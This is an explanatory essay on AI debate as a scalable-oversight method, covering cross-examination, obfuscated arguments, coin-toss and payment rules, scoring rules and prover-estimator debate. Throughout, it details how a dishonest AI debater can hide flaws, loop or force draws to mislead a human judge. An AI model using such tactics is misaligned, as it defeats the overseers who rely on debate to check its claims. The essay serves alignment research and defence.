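Their illustration resembles the servers' search for a faulty step, but without hashes to commit either side to an exact state. Suppose that each state is too large for the judge to read in full, and that the defender can only describe states in words. She makes a false claim about how a computation of 2ⁿ steps ends, then describes the state halfway through. The start and the claimed end are exact, so the challenger can work out which halfway state each half of the computation would require. These two states differ in at least one bit. He asks her for that bit and attacks the half that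 her answer makes false.

Soon the debate reaches a stretch whose beginning, middle and end are all described vaguely. Each description can fit exponentially many exact states, and the challenger cannot find out which half contains the error with any practical number of questions.

With cross-examination, the defender's opponent can question a copy of the defender saved at the start of the debate. If the copy's answers reflect a definite state at every point in the computation, the opponent can treat them as commitments and trace the error to a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the defender describes one of those bits differently to make the step look correct, the opponent can ask the saved copy about that bit several times and show the judge that the answers conflict. Like a hash, the copy commits the defender to its original claims, and it also fixes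 what the defender's words mean.

The result requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These have polynomial-length proofs that a fast checker can verify using random numbers. The move to NEXP is therefore a poor guide to what real debaters could establish.

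Cross-examination has a more practical use in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, where both debaters work in polynomial time. The defender writes out a whole computation, the challenger names the location of a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that location. In the paper's protocol without cross-examination, the judge's time grows with the memory the computation uses, but with cross-examination it depends on the length of a single oracle query and the logarithm of the number of steps. Developers can create the copies needed for cross-examination by running the same language model several times or by deleting earlier messages from its context.

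*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) applies the idea to the judge's own computation. One debater simulates it step by step, and the other points to an alleged error for the judge to check. The paper proves that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of queries the judge must make grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

### Unstable play and forced draws

Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by switching. A dishonest debater wants her copies to agree with one another but to be unpredictable to her opponent, who is also a copy. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and a team loses if its members choose different moves. If one team reliably chooses rock, the other can predict this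 and choose paper, but if its members choose at random, they will often fail to match. Training on such a game might lead to strange or unstable behaviour.

They also worried that a dishonest debater could force a draw, for example by delaying or causing confusion, and that cross-examination might create new ways to do so. Barnes told Filan that draws were as concerning as dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

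When a debate ended without any contested objections, the team told the judge to assume that the conceded ones were probably valid and that no other obvious ones remained. The team was fairly sure this assumption was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater contests it only if he is more likely to win that dispute than to win the debate after conceding the objection. A concession can therefore reflect a debater's chances of winning more than whether the objection is valid.

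### Copying people

The team could not save copies of its human debaters, so it looked for games that would create similar incentives. In one, a debater who receives an unexpected answer can return to the statement in question, get the opponent to confirm the answer and continue from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep rewinding.

In the other version, each debater has a partner who leaves the room before the debate starts. If the challenger suspects that the defender has tailored an answer to what happened later, the defender's partner returns and answers the same question after reading only the debate up to the disputed statement and any notes on what it meant. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and tries to guess which answer came from the defender's partner. If the guess is right, the challenger's team wins.

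People who commented on the report by Barnes and colleagues found several ways to abuse the option to call for a guess. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of convincing the judge has a reason to call for a guess, even if a wrong guess means losing. A debater could also call for a guess to let a partner read the debate and learn what to do next. If each game allowed only one guess, a dishonest team might use it up early so that the honest team couldn't use it.

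One commenter suggested allowing only yes-or-no questions and making the defender lose whenever her answer differed from her partner's, but noted that a challenger could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree. Someone else pointed out that the defender and her partner could agree to answer "yes" to everything, though the challenger might then word questions so that "yes" helped his case.

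Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version when they described it. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had described a simpler one in which the absent partner answers the question. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean and removes the incentive to risk a guess.

### What cross-examination leaves open

In the first report, the team said that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and gave several examples. Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed the ambiguity problem by changing the rules. Neither claim is based on a comparison of debates with and without cross-examination, so the argument from the iceberg example is stronger than the experimental evidence.

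A debater who has to stick to one meaning can still choose which true things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a protocol in which the defender reports a probability for each step of a computation and the judge tolerates small errors. The defender can shift her reports slightly to pass on information unrelated to the question, without reducing her chance of winning. Each shift reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The result comes from a mathematical model and concerns what else the judge comes to believe, even when the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner look for small deviations that persist across several rounds, though this gives the judge more work.

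The challenger still has to find the flaw himself. Once the defender has said what she means by "the iceberg", he can see which half of a two-part argument is false. But in longer arguments, honest debaters were sometimes sure the conclusion was wrong but could not say which step contained the mistake.

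## Obfuscated arguments: neither debater knows which subclaim is false

Being free to attack any subclaim helps a challenger little if he cannot tell which one is false. The OpenAI team found that dishonest debaters in the physics debates could often put him in this position, using what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is false, but it has too many steps to search and only a few are flawed. Neither debater knows which ones, so the defender does not have to hide them.

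Irving and others had warned several years earlier that playing a debate well might take more computation than the debaters have. The team was surprised that people arguing in ordinary language could create this situation on purpose, with arguments that looked much like honest ones.

### A number with no known factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography that is the product of two large primes. A computer can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Refined versions of this test work quickly on very long numbers, but nobody has published a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

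Suppose the defender claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and supports her claim with two subclaims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none between X and RSA-2048 itself. She chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely to be in either range. The challenger knows that at least one subclaim is false, but not which. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, he can say that the first has a 50% chance of being true and that the second has no chance of being true if the first is. These probabilities accurately describe what he knows, but he still doesn't know which subclaim to dispute.

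The smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 cannot exceed the number's square root, so the debate can be limited to candidates up to about 10³⁰⁸. If each round halves that range, about 1,024 correct choices leave only the factor. Anyone who could reliably pick the false subclaim in each round could therefore factor RSA-2048. For 91, the range is 2 to 9, and three choices narrow it to 6 to 9, then 6 to 7, then 7. The judge divides 91 by 7 and the challenger wins. The judge's last step would be just as easy for RSA-2048, but the challenger has no practical way to steer the debate to the factor.

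### The odds of guessing

Suppose that every false claim in an argument rests on *q* subclaims, exactly one of them false, and that the debate goes down *d* levels. A challenger who guesses at each level reaches the flaw with probability

1/q^d

With four subclaims at each of five levels, he finds the flaw in one of every 1,024 debates on average. He would need about 710 independent attempts for an even chance of finding it.

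A counting problem gives the same odds. A warehouse has 1,024 shelves, and its stock list is one item too high for one of them. Delivery and sales records show both debaters that the total is off by one, but not which shelf is wrong. Each time the defender splits the disputed shelves in half, the error is equally likely to be in either half, so the challenger has to guess which one to dispute. After ten splits, he has one chance in 1,024 of having reached the shelf with the error. Splitting the shelves into four parts five times gives the same odds, because he is still looking for one shelf among 1,024. He could count every shelf, but the debate was meant to avoid that.

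Real debaters will often have some idea of where the flaw is. If the challenger picks the false subclaim with probability *p* at each level, his chance of reaching the flaw is *p* multiplied by itself *d* times:

| Chance of choosing correctly at each level | After 5 levels | After 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in about 1.1 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 32 | 1 in about 1 million |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
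| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Narrowing a million-step argument down to one step takes about twenty levels of halving, so even a challenger who picks the flawed half nine times out of ten at each level will usually miss the flaw.

### Building an argument that hides its own flaw

Barnes and Christiano show that in formal logic the defender only needs a supply of statements that neither debater can settle. She doesn't need an unusual problem like factoring for every lie.

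Let F be a false claim, and let A be a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The defender makes two subclaims, "A" and "if A, then F". An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, only the first subclaim is false, and if A is true, only the second is false, because F is false. Finding the false subclaim therefore requires determining whether A is true.

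She can then split both subclaims in the same way, using two more unsettled statements, B and C. To support "A", she claims

1. if B, then A
2. if (if B, then A), then A

To support "if A, then F", she claims

3. if C, then (if A, then F)
4. if (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F)

The false one depends on A, B and C:

| A | The other statement that matters | False claim |
|---|---|---|
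| False | B is true | 1 |
| False | B is false | 2 |
| True | C is true | 3 |
| True | C is false | 4 |

If A, B and C are independent and each equally likely to be true or false, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. She can repeat the step as often as she likes, each time halving the chance that any particular claim is false.

The informal recipe follows the same pattern. The defender looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support her answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, and repeats the procedure on whichever of these two claims the debate moves to.

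Suppose both debaters expect the change in the pull request to fail because they have seen many similar changes fail. The defender might claim that the payment code behaves the same on the live servers as on the test machines, and that if it does, the merge is safe. The challenger does not know which claim to attack, because any failure could come from a difference between the machines or from something else. After enough repetitions, either the defender is defending something true, or she has collected enough false assumptions to easily support a false answer.

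Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without going through every claim.

The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, and the questions were deliberately counterintuitive. The examples are good evidence that debaters who can solve a problem one way may be unable to refute an argument that approaches it differently. They are weaker evidence about debaters who know the subject thoroughly.

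### Arguments that look alike to the judge

The challenger in the factoring debate has a good argument of his own. He can present a test that shows RSA-2048 is composite, along with a proof that the test never wrongly classifies a prime as composite. The proof first establishes a lemma (an intermediate mathematical result), then shows that the lemma implies this conclusion. The defender can give him the same answer he gave her, that she doesn't know which step of his proof is wrong but is sure that one of them is.

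The judge now has two arguments, each attacked by a debater who cannot point to a mistake. Every step in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If an argument has 1,024 steps and a single flaw, a judge who checks 100 steps at random finds nothing wrong about 90% of the time.

A default verdict would not solve this. If the judge upholds an argument whenever the last claim is correct, a defender with one flaw among 1,024 leaves nearly always wins, so the debate is no longer sound. If the judge rejects any long argument that the challenger says has a flaw somewhere, a dishonest challenger can make that accusation against every true answer, so the debate is no longer complete. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers a rule under which a debater must find a flaw in the opponent's argument or lose, which lets a dishonest debater force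 a draw with an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would give obfuscated arguments away. One candidate was that they do not follow the reasoning by which the debater reached her answer. But honest debaters often know an answer through intuition or shortcuts, and have to construct a different argument for a layperson. Another was that obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step. So were the honest ones: two honest arguments about the physics problems had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. (Some of their leaves also asked the judge to tell apart very similar probabilities.)

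The factoring example may be one of the easier cases. Barnes and Christiano do not expect it to defeat debate, because the honest side might convince the judge that errors in a proof about primes are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. Failure to find an error would then be some evidence that the proof is correct. In other subjects, the honest debater may be unable to show such a difference in difficulty, or may know of it only from having seen many similar problems.

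A commenter suggested letting the debaters argue directly about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but a debater's reasons for thinking an argument is obfuscated might be hard to defend before a judge. For example, a physicist may recognise from experience which of two approaches to a problem will get messy, but be unable to prove it.

### Which long arguments to trust

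Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in a bad one. Such a search can work if the argument is small, or if it is robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. If an argument with 1,024 leaves fails only when at least 256 of them are false, checking one random leaf exposes a bad argument at least a quarter of the time, and checking ten independently chosen leaves does so at least 94% of the time.

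Debate could still help people check arguments too large for them to read, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. The researchers had hoped that debaters could vouch for an enormous argument by examining only the parts that mattered. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. For such decisions, they think developers will need either a class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without a debate.

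Barnes has since suggested that obfuscation may be possible only in circumstances that people can learn to recognise. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy in arguments about factors, but it may be hard in other subjects, and people may be able to tell when it is. She proposes trying to build an obfuscated argument for a primality test to see what obstacles arise. Her view is harder to defend for beliefs that a model has learned from many examples, such as how to translate a language it has seen only without translations. Even there, she thinks a lie might soon lead to contradictions.

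Her comment responded to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), which explores a way to expose a defender who claims to know things she cannot know. In the factoring debate, the challenger multiplies two primes of his choosing and asks a fresh copy of the defender about the factors of the product, which he already knows. If the copy gets it wrong, he has evidence that the defender was also guessing about the original number.

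The method requires the challenger to produce solved problems that the defender cannot distinguish from real ones, which is sometimes impossible. For example, a puzzle might ask for an input whose hash equals a given target. The challenger can make a solved puzzle by picking an input and computing its hash, but only if he is free to choose the target. Otherwise, making a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one. The defender might also answer "I don't know" to the planted question. This counts against her only if the planted question is about as hard as the real one, and according to the discussion of the post, nobody had a useful way to formalise that condition.

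Many everyday questions may be less troublesome than factoring. When someone asks for the best plan or product, more thinking usually produces a better answer, so giving the challenger extra time can reveal that the defender's answer was poor. With factoring, extra time brings no visible progress until a factor appears. The post's discussion suggests looking for a shared structure in such all-or-nothing problems that a protocol could exploit. Barnes's suggestion remains a conjecture.

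### Writing out every step

Another reply is to show the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol for this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The defender writes out every step in a form that a human could judge, and the judge checks only the step the challenger disputes, without breaking it down further.

The challenger still chooses, but he can now work through the same instructions himself and compare each step with his own result. If both debaters can predict how a human would judge any single step, as the model requires, an honest challenger can recognise the mistake when he reaches it. For work that takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions put to the human does not grow with *T*. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits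 on the honest debater's time and the judge's work.

This defeats the factoring trick. If the judge can check only individual divisions, a defender who claims RSA-2048 has no factors has to write out a division for each possible factor, and there are far too many. The challenger can prove the number is composite with only a few thousand multiplications of large numbers, each of which he can break into simple steps.

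Human judgements are less definite than divisions, so the paper also has a version for questions on which people disagree. In its example, the defender reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. She must state how likely a human is to agree, say 75%. The debaters then use a random number to settle the answer for the rest of the review. Each contributes part of the number without seeing the other's part, so neither can control the outcome. If the challenger disputes the 75%, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to her figure.

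This version works well only if small errors in such figures do not change the conclusion much. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number *K*. If no individual probability is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves effort only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*. An honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeated debates can raise this figure. A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, checking one disputed step takes about 20 million human judgements even when *K* is 1. Those constants were chosen for the proof, and a practical version would need much smaller ones.

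The biggest drawback is the length of the written argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the defender of a pull request would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, which they call a significant sacrifice. The protocol also cannot handle work that an AI does with learned shortcuts if the full human-readable version is too long to write.

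Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only it understands, and a human needs 1,000 smaller steps to check each of them. The full argument has a million steps. A debate with two levels would need far fewer. The defender lists her 1,000 steps, the challenger disputes one, and she writes out only the 1,000 steps beneath it, for a total of 2,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that even this small amount of recursion allows obfuscated arguments. The defender can fill her first list with answers, one of them wrong, to questions that neither debater can settle. The challenger again has to guess which answer is wrong or have her write out the full argument.

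Two later protocols keep the recursion but change how the next subclaim is chosen. In one, the challenger assigns probabilities to the subclaims and the defender chooses the next one. In the other, by Li and colleagues, the challenger can either draw a subclaim from a weighted lottery or win by showing that the defender's list is too sensitive to small errors.

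## Choosing by coin toss or by payment

Outside experiments, nobody knows in advance which debater is dishonest, so developers need a selection rule that treats both alike. Barnes and Christiano describe two such rules, a random draw and a payment, in an appendix to their report. Both are meant for disputes in which the honest debater knows where the flaw is, and neither solves the problem of obfuscated arguments.

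### A draw between two proposals

Under the first rule, each debater proposes a disputed point for the next round, and a coin toss picks one of the two. An honest debater who has found the flaw has a 50% chance of moving the debate towards it, however long the list of subclaims. If the next point were instead drawn at random from a hundred subclaims, only one of them false, the debate would reach the false one 1% of the time.

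A defender who always chose the subclaim could keep the debate about the pull request away from the payment library in every round. With the coin toss, she can do so only when she wins the toss, but that may still be enough for her to win the debate. If a single choice lets her take the debate to a point that the judge will get wrong, the challenger has to win every toss to stop her. His chance of doing so is one in four over two rounds and one in 32 over five.

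### Looping

The toss also allows what Barnes and Christiano call looping, in which the dishonest debater takes the debate back to the same question whenever she has control. In the pull request example, she might keep returning to what it means for a library to "support" a feature. The debate could go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge can decide.

A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, gives an idea of the delay. Suppose the challenger needs *d* choices in a row to reach a leaf, and every choice the defender makes sends the debate back to the start. Let E(d) be the expected number of rounds. The challenger first needs *d* − 1 choices in a row, which takes E(d − 1) rounds on average, and then has to win one more toss. Half the time he loses it and starts again, so

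E(d) = E(d − 1) + 1 + ½E(d)

Since E(0) is 0, this gives

E(d) = 2^(d+1) − 2

| Choices the challenger needs | Rounds if he always chooses | Expected rounds if her turns only waste time | Expected rounds if her turns reset the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2,046 |

A real looper would probably do less damage, because the judge might notice the repetition and the challenger could reuse his earlier arguments. Barnes and colleagues' earlier rules set a maximum number of rounds, which guarantees that the debate ends but not that it produces a useful result. In this model, a challenger who needs five choices in a row gets them within 20 rounds only about a quarter of the time.

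### Paying for the choice

To stop looping, Barnes and Christiano make debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. They call this a recursion payment. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to pay:

- If neither is willing, the debate ends.
- If only one is willing, that debater chooses where the debate goes next.
- If both are willing, a random draw decides which of them chooses.

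This works only if debaters care about their score, since one who cared only about winning would give up any amount of it. Barnes and Christiano had another reason to use scores. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks the debater whose estimate turns out closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

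The protocol instead uses a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the highest expected score when they report the probability they believe. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 points less. The debaters are trained to maximise their expected score, so they should give up points to choose the subclaim only if the choice is likely to gain them more than they lose.

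Suppose winning is worth 1 point more than losing, and each choice costs 0.02 points. A looper pays 0.02 each time she returns the debate to where it was, so fifty loops cost as much as she could gain by winning. If she stops offering to pay, the challenger makes every choice. An argument that needs five choices then takes five rounds instead of an expected 62, and he pays 0.10.

The looper might keep going in the hope that the challenger gives up first. Each debater makes half the choices on average, so 62 rounds cost each of them 0.62. The challenger still gains 0.38 after his payments, while the looper loses both the debate and 0.62. But if he needs six choices in a row, the debate takes 126 rounds on average and costs each side 1.26, which is more than a win is worth, so he would do better to give up. A looper who never stopped could therefore defeat an honest debater whose argument is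 moderately deep, although she would lose heavily against anyone who didn't give up.

The price also limits how deep an honest debater can go when nobody loops. Ten choices cost him 0.20, and twenty, about the number needed to narrow a million-step argument to one step, cost 0.40. How many he will pay for depends on his chance of winning if the debate stops now. If that chance is 50%, he can gain at most 0.50 by continuing, so he will pay for no more than 24 choices. If it is 90%, he will pay for no more than four.

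A dishonest debater can therefore protect a false claim by making its refutation too deep to be worth paying for. A price of 0.001 would make much deeper refutations worthwhile, but a looper could then buy a thousand loops for the value of a win. Barnes and Christiano say only that the payment should be small, and they do not report testing how different prices affect play.

### When neither side will pay

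If neither debater will pay, the judge has to decide how to treat the remaining claims. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (July 2020), abramdemski asked how a judge should reach a verdict. Christiano answered that if no time remains, the judge should make a best guess from what the debaters have said, and that if time remains but neither debater challenges a statement, the judge should assume that both could have defended everything they said.

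A price makes that assumption less safe. The challenger may leave a statement alone because it is true, or because refuting it would gain him less than 0.02. With an obfuscated argument, he may know there is a flaw but have only one chance in 1,024 of reaching it. His expected gain is then at most about 0.001, so even the first payment isn't worthwhile. If he says nothing and the judge assumes the defender could have defended every step, the defender wins.

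The judge could instead distrust any disputed claim unless the debater who made it pays part of their score to continue the argument down to a leaf, which the judge can check. This works well against circular arguments. Suppose the defender supports A with B, and B with A, and the challenger gives a different answer without paying. If the defender does not pay either, the judge sees two unsupported answers and has no reason to believe hers. If she does pay, she loses part of her score every round and never reaches a leaf. An honest debater's argument does reach one, so he can pay as long as the argument isn't too deep.

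But this rule doesn't catch obfuscated arguments, since the defender can pay 0.20 for ten choices and will almost certainly reach a true leaf. It also lets a dishonest challenger dispute true claims for free, while the honest defender has to pay to prove them.

### Fining the debater who is refuted

The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a different penalty. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new reply defeats the previous argument. If it does, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who has run out of honest replies can concede and avoid further losses.

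The difference between 1 and 2 matters because the debate may end before the opponent can expose a lie. Let *p* be the chance that it ends after a dishonest reply that convinces the judge, and suppose that the opponent will refute the reply if the debate continues. The liar's expected gain is

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative unless the debate is more likely than not to stop there. If she lost only 1 point when refuted, her expected gain would be *p*, so lying would always be better than conceding.

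The researcher Vojtech Kovarik, quoted in the essay, argues that one debater's gain should always equal the other's loss. He imagines a debater who could point out a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the debater may prefer to say nothing. Recursion payments create a milder version of this problem if neither debater receives them, because both then save by ending the debate early. Giving the payment to the opponent would keep the total score constant.

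In the discussion below the essay, Rohin Shah raised a more basic difficulty. If every argument, honest or dishonest, has a reply that convinces the judge, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable way to play, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest replies from dishonest ones. The author accepted this and conceded that the case for the uneven scores was weak. The objection also applies to payments, which help honest debaters only if honest arguments take less work than dishonest ones to reach something the judge can settle.

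### Disputing the step from the claims to the answer

Barnes and Christiano add to every round the question of which answer is better, given what both sides have said in that round. When the listed claims are all true but misleading together, an honest debater can turn to this question, accept every claim, and still argue that the claims do not support the conclusion.

By this stage, the team had replaced the earlier format of claims and objections with competing answers to questions. Each debater supports an answer with several subquestions and their answers, and may offer different answers to the opponent's subquestions. The team made the change because it is not always clear whether a claim is true. For example, "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false because France has no king. Asking which of two answers is better avoids this problem.

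If the defender of the pull request leaves the payment library off her list, the challenger has no false claim to attack, so he proposes the added question. In the next round, the defender argues that her three remaining claims are enough. The challenger replies that the new code also needs a library feature that is missing on the live servers. If she disputes this, the debate can move to the library's version, which the judge can check.

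The challenger has to know what is missing, and the judge has to recognise that it matters. The added question also lets the defender loop easily. It appears in every round and concerns the whole round, so she can keep proposing it instead of moving to a narrower point. With recursion payments, she loses part of her score each time she returns to it.

### Sampling one disagreement

A simpler rule appears in the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a 2024 summary of the safety team's work. A critic of debate imagines an inventor who shows a manager a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. An expert says that perpetual motion is impossible, but the manager does not know why. The inventor plugs something into the box, the box produces a little electricity, and the manager finds this very convincing.

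A team member replied that the expert could break the argument into smaller claims and let the inventor say which ones he disputes. The judge's side would then sample one of the disputed claims and ignore the rest. If that claim concerned the conservation of energy, the expert might say that people have tested the principle many times, that the evidence strongly favours it and that scientists overwhelmingly accept it. The inventor would again say what he disputes, and the judge's side would sample again. The manager would not need to understand any claim that was not sampled.

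Neither debater controls the draw, so neither can keep returning the debate to a favourite question. An informed challenger can also limit the draw by disputing few claims. In the pull request, he disputes only the claim about the library, so that claim is certain to be drawn. When the dishonest side disputes true claims, the honest side should win whichever one is drawn, provided the judge decides it correctly.

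The draw offers less protection when some disagreements confuse the judge. Suppose a debate has five levels with five disagreements at each, and the judge would get one of the five wrong at every level. A debater who can propose that one in every round, and has an even chance of winning each coin toss, will bring the debate to a disagreement the judge gets wrong 97% of the time. With a random draw among all five, the figure is 67%. She can increase it by raising more misleading disagreements. For example, if one of four disagreements would mislead the judge, splitting it into three raises the chance of drawing a misleading one from a quarter to a half, because three of the six are then misleading.

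In a related complaint, the critic asked whether all sub-arguments should count equally and what happens when several depend on the same one. If every sub-argument has an equal chance of being chosen, whoever divides up the argument decides these questions. Li and colleagues instead use weighted chances and prove guarantees for their lottery.

The critic also asked what happens if the manager does not know what energy is and nobody can explain it. The team member did not expect the gap between debaters and judges to be that large if the debaters had unlimited time to explain, and wanted to keep it small by improving the judges' abilities along with the debaters'. The team member thought the debate would probably still work without an appeal to scientific consensus, but would have to be larger. There would be no such consensus on discoveries that only an AI had made.

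## Prover-estimator debate: the defender chooses

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. The defender, or prover, lists her subclaims, and the only task of the challenger, or estimator, is to estimate how likely each one is to be false. He can do this even if he knows that the argument is flawed but not where. The defender then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is wrong, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

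*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. Its author and its reviewer would both expect bugs, but neither could say where. If the reviewer had to choose the disputed line, he would have to guess. In prover-estimator debate, he can say that each part is probably fine but the whole probably isn't, and the author has to show that one of the reviewer's estimates is off.

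### One round

The defender first says whether the answer to the main question is yes or no, and the challenger gives the probability that it is yes. The rounds then count down from *d* to 0. In each round, p_k is the probability that the challenger has already given to the claim under debate. A round before the last goes as follows:

1. The defender says whether p_k is too low, too high or about right. The rules record this as a_k, which is 1, −1 or 0.
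2. She lists *q* subclaims that together settle the claim.
3. The challenger gives a joint forecast, which assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. He can state it in steps: the probability that subclaim 1 is true, then the probability that subclaim 2 is true given the answer to subclaim 1, and so on.
4. A random draw from his forecast marks each subclaim true or false. The agreed rule, such as AND, turns these marks into a result *M* for the claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
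5. The defender receives the reward below, and the challenger loses the same amount.
6. She picks a subclaim for the next round, and the probability that his forecast gave it becomes p_(k−1).

The reward in step 5 is

r^k × a_k × (M − p_k)

The average value of *M* is the probability that the challenger's new forecast implies for the claim, so the defender earns points when that forecast contradicts his earlier one in the direction she predicted. Suppose he gave the claim a 30% chance of being true, and his forecast for its subclaims implies 80%. The defender gains 0.5 × r^k on average if she said that 30% was too low, and loses that much if she said it was too high.

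In the final round, the judge's answer replaces the challenger's forecast. Let *O* be 1 if the judge finds the last claim true and 0 otherwise. The defender receives

a_0 × (O − p_0)

As in cross-examination, a copy of the defender that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence for this check.

The defender also gets a starting reward of r^(d+1) if her answer to the main question matches an answer drawn at random using the challenger's first probability. If he gives her answer an 80% chance of being right, she receives this reward 80% of the time. In the revised analysis, r is 1/ρ, where ρ measures how sensitive the defender's arguments may be to small errors. With ρ = 4, each round counts four times as much as the one before.

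### Why choosing does not win the debate

In the unsafe pull request, a defender who could choose the subclaim won by moving the debate to the tests, which did pass. Suppose she does the same here, after the challenger has given the tests a 99% chance of passing. She says 99% is too low, the judge confirms that the tests pass, and she gains 0.01. A true subclaim earns her almost nothing if the challenger already believes it. If he also knows that the library subclaim is false, he gives the merge almost no chance of being safe, so she gets almost none of the starting reward either.

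The harder case is one in which he cannot find the flaw. Suppose that the defender supports a false claim with ten subclaims joined by AND, that exactly one is false, and that neither debater has any idea which. The challenger gives each a 1/10 chance of being false. If he treated the ten as independent, his forecast would leave a 35% chance that all of them were true. But he knows that one is false, and his joint forecast can include this. He gives subclaim 1 a 9/10 chance of being true, subclaim 2 an 8/9 chance if subclaim 1 is true, subclaim 3 a 7/8 chance if both are true, and so on. If the first nine are all true, the tenth has no chance. Multiplying these gives

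9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0

His forecast therefore gives the conclusion a probability of zero, although he considers each subclaim 90% likely. This matches the probability he gave the main claim at the start, so she gains nothing from the consistency check.

The defender still has to pick a subclaim. If the judge can decide it directly and she says the challenger's 90% estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says the estimate is too high. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims under that subclaim, the challenger gives each of them a 1/100 chance of being false. Under the older rules he would have had a 1/100 chance of reaching the flaw, but here he doesn't have to reach it.

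This depends on the defender knowing no more than the challenger about where the flaw is. A commenter on the post, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if only the defender knows. In the example, she could pick the false subclaim, say that 90% was too high and gain 0.9 for exposing her own lie. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with the same abilities, such as copies of one model, and that the challenger should be able to see the defender's reasoning or context. Irving accepted that the guarantee would fail if the defender were a stronger or very different model.

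### Stability

A dishonest challenger can reject a true conclusion by casting a little doubt on every subclaim, so that an honest defender can gain only a little from disputing any one of them. How well this works depends on how much small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can change the conclusion's probability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's forecast probability is within ε of the truth, the probability implied for the conclusion is within ρ × ε of the truth. True subclaims count as 1 and false ones as 0.

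Suppose a conclusion holds if more than half of twelve studies support it, and eight do. If two of those eight are wrong, only six are left and the conclusion fails. To cast as much doubt as possible on the conclusion while staying within one percentage point of the truth about each study, the challenger sorts the eight into four pairs. It claims that each pair has a 1% chance of being wrong together, and that no more than one pair is ever wrong at a time. On these estimates, each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion has a 4% chance of being false.

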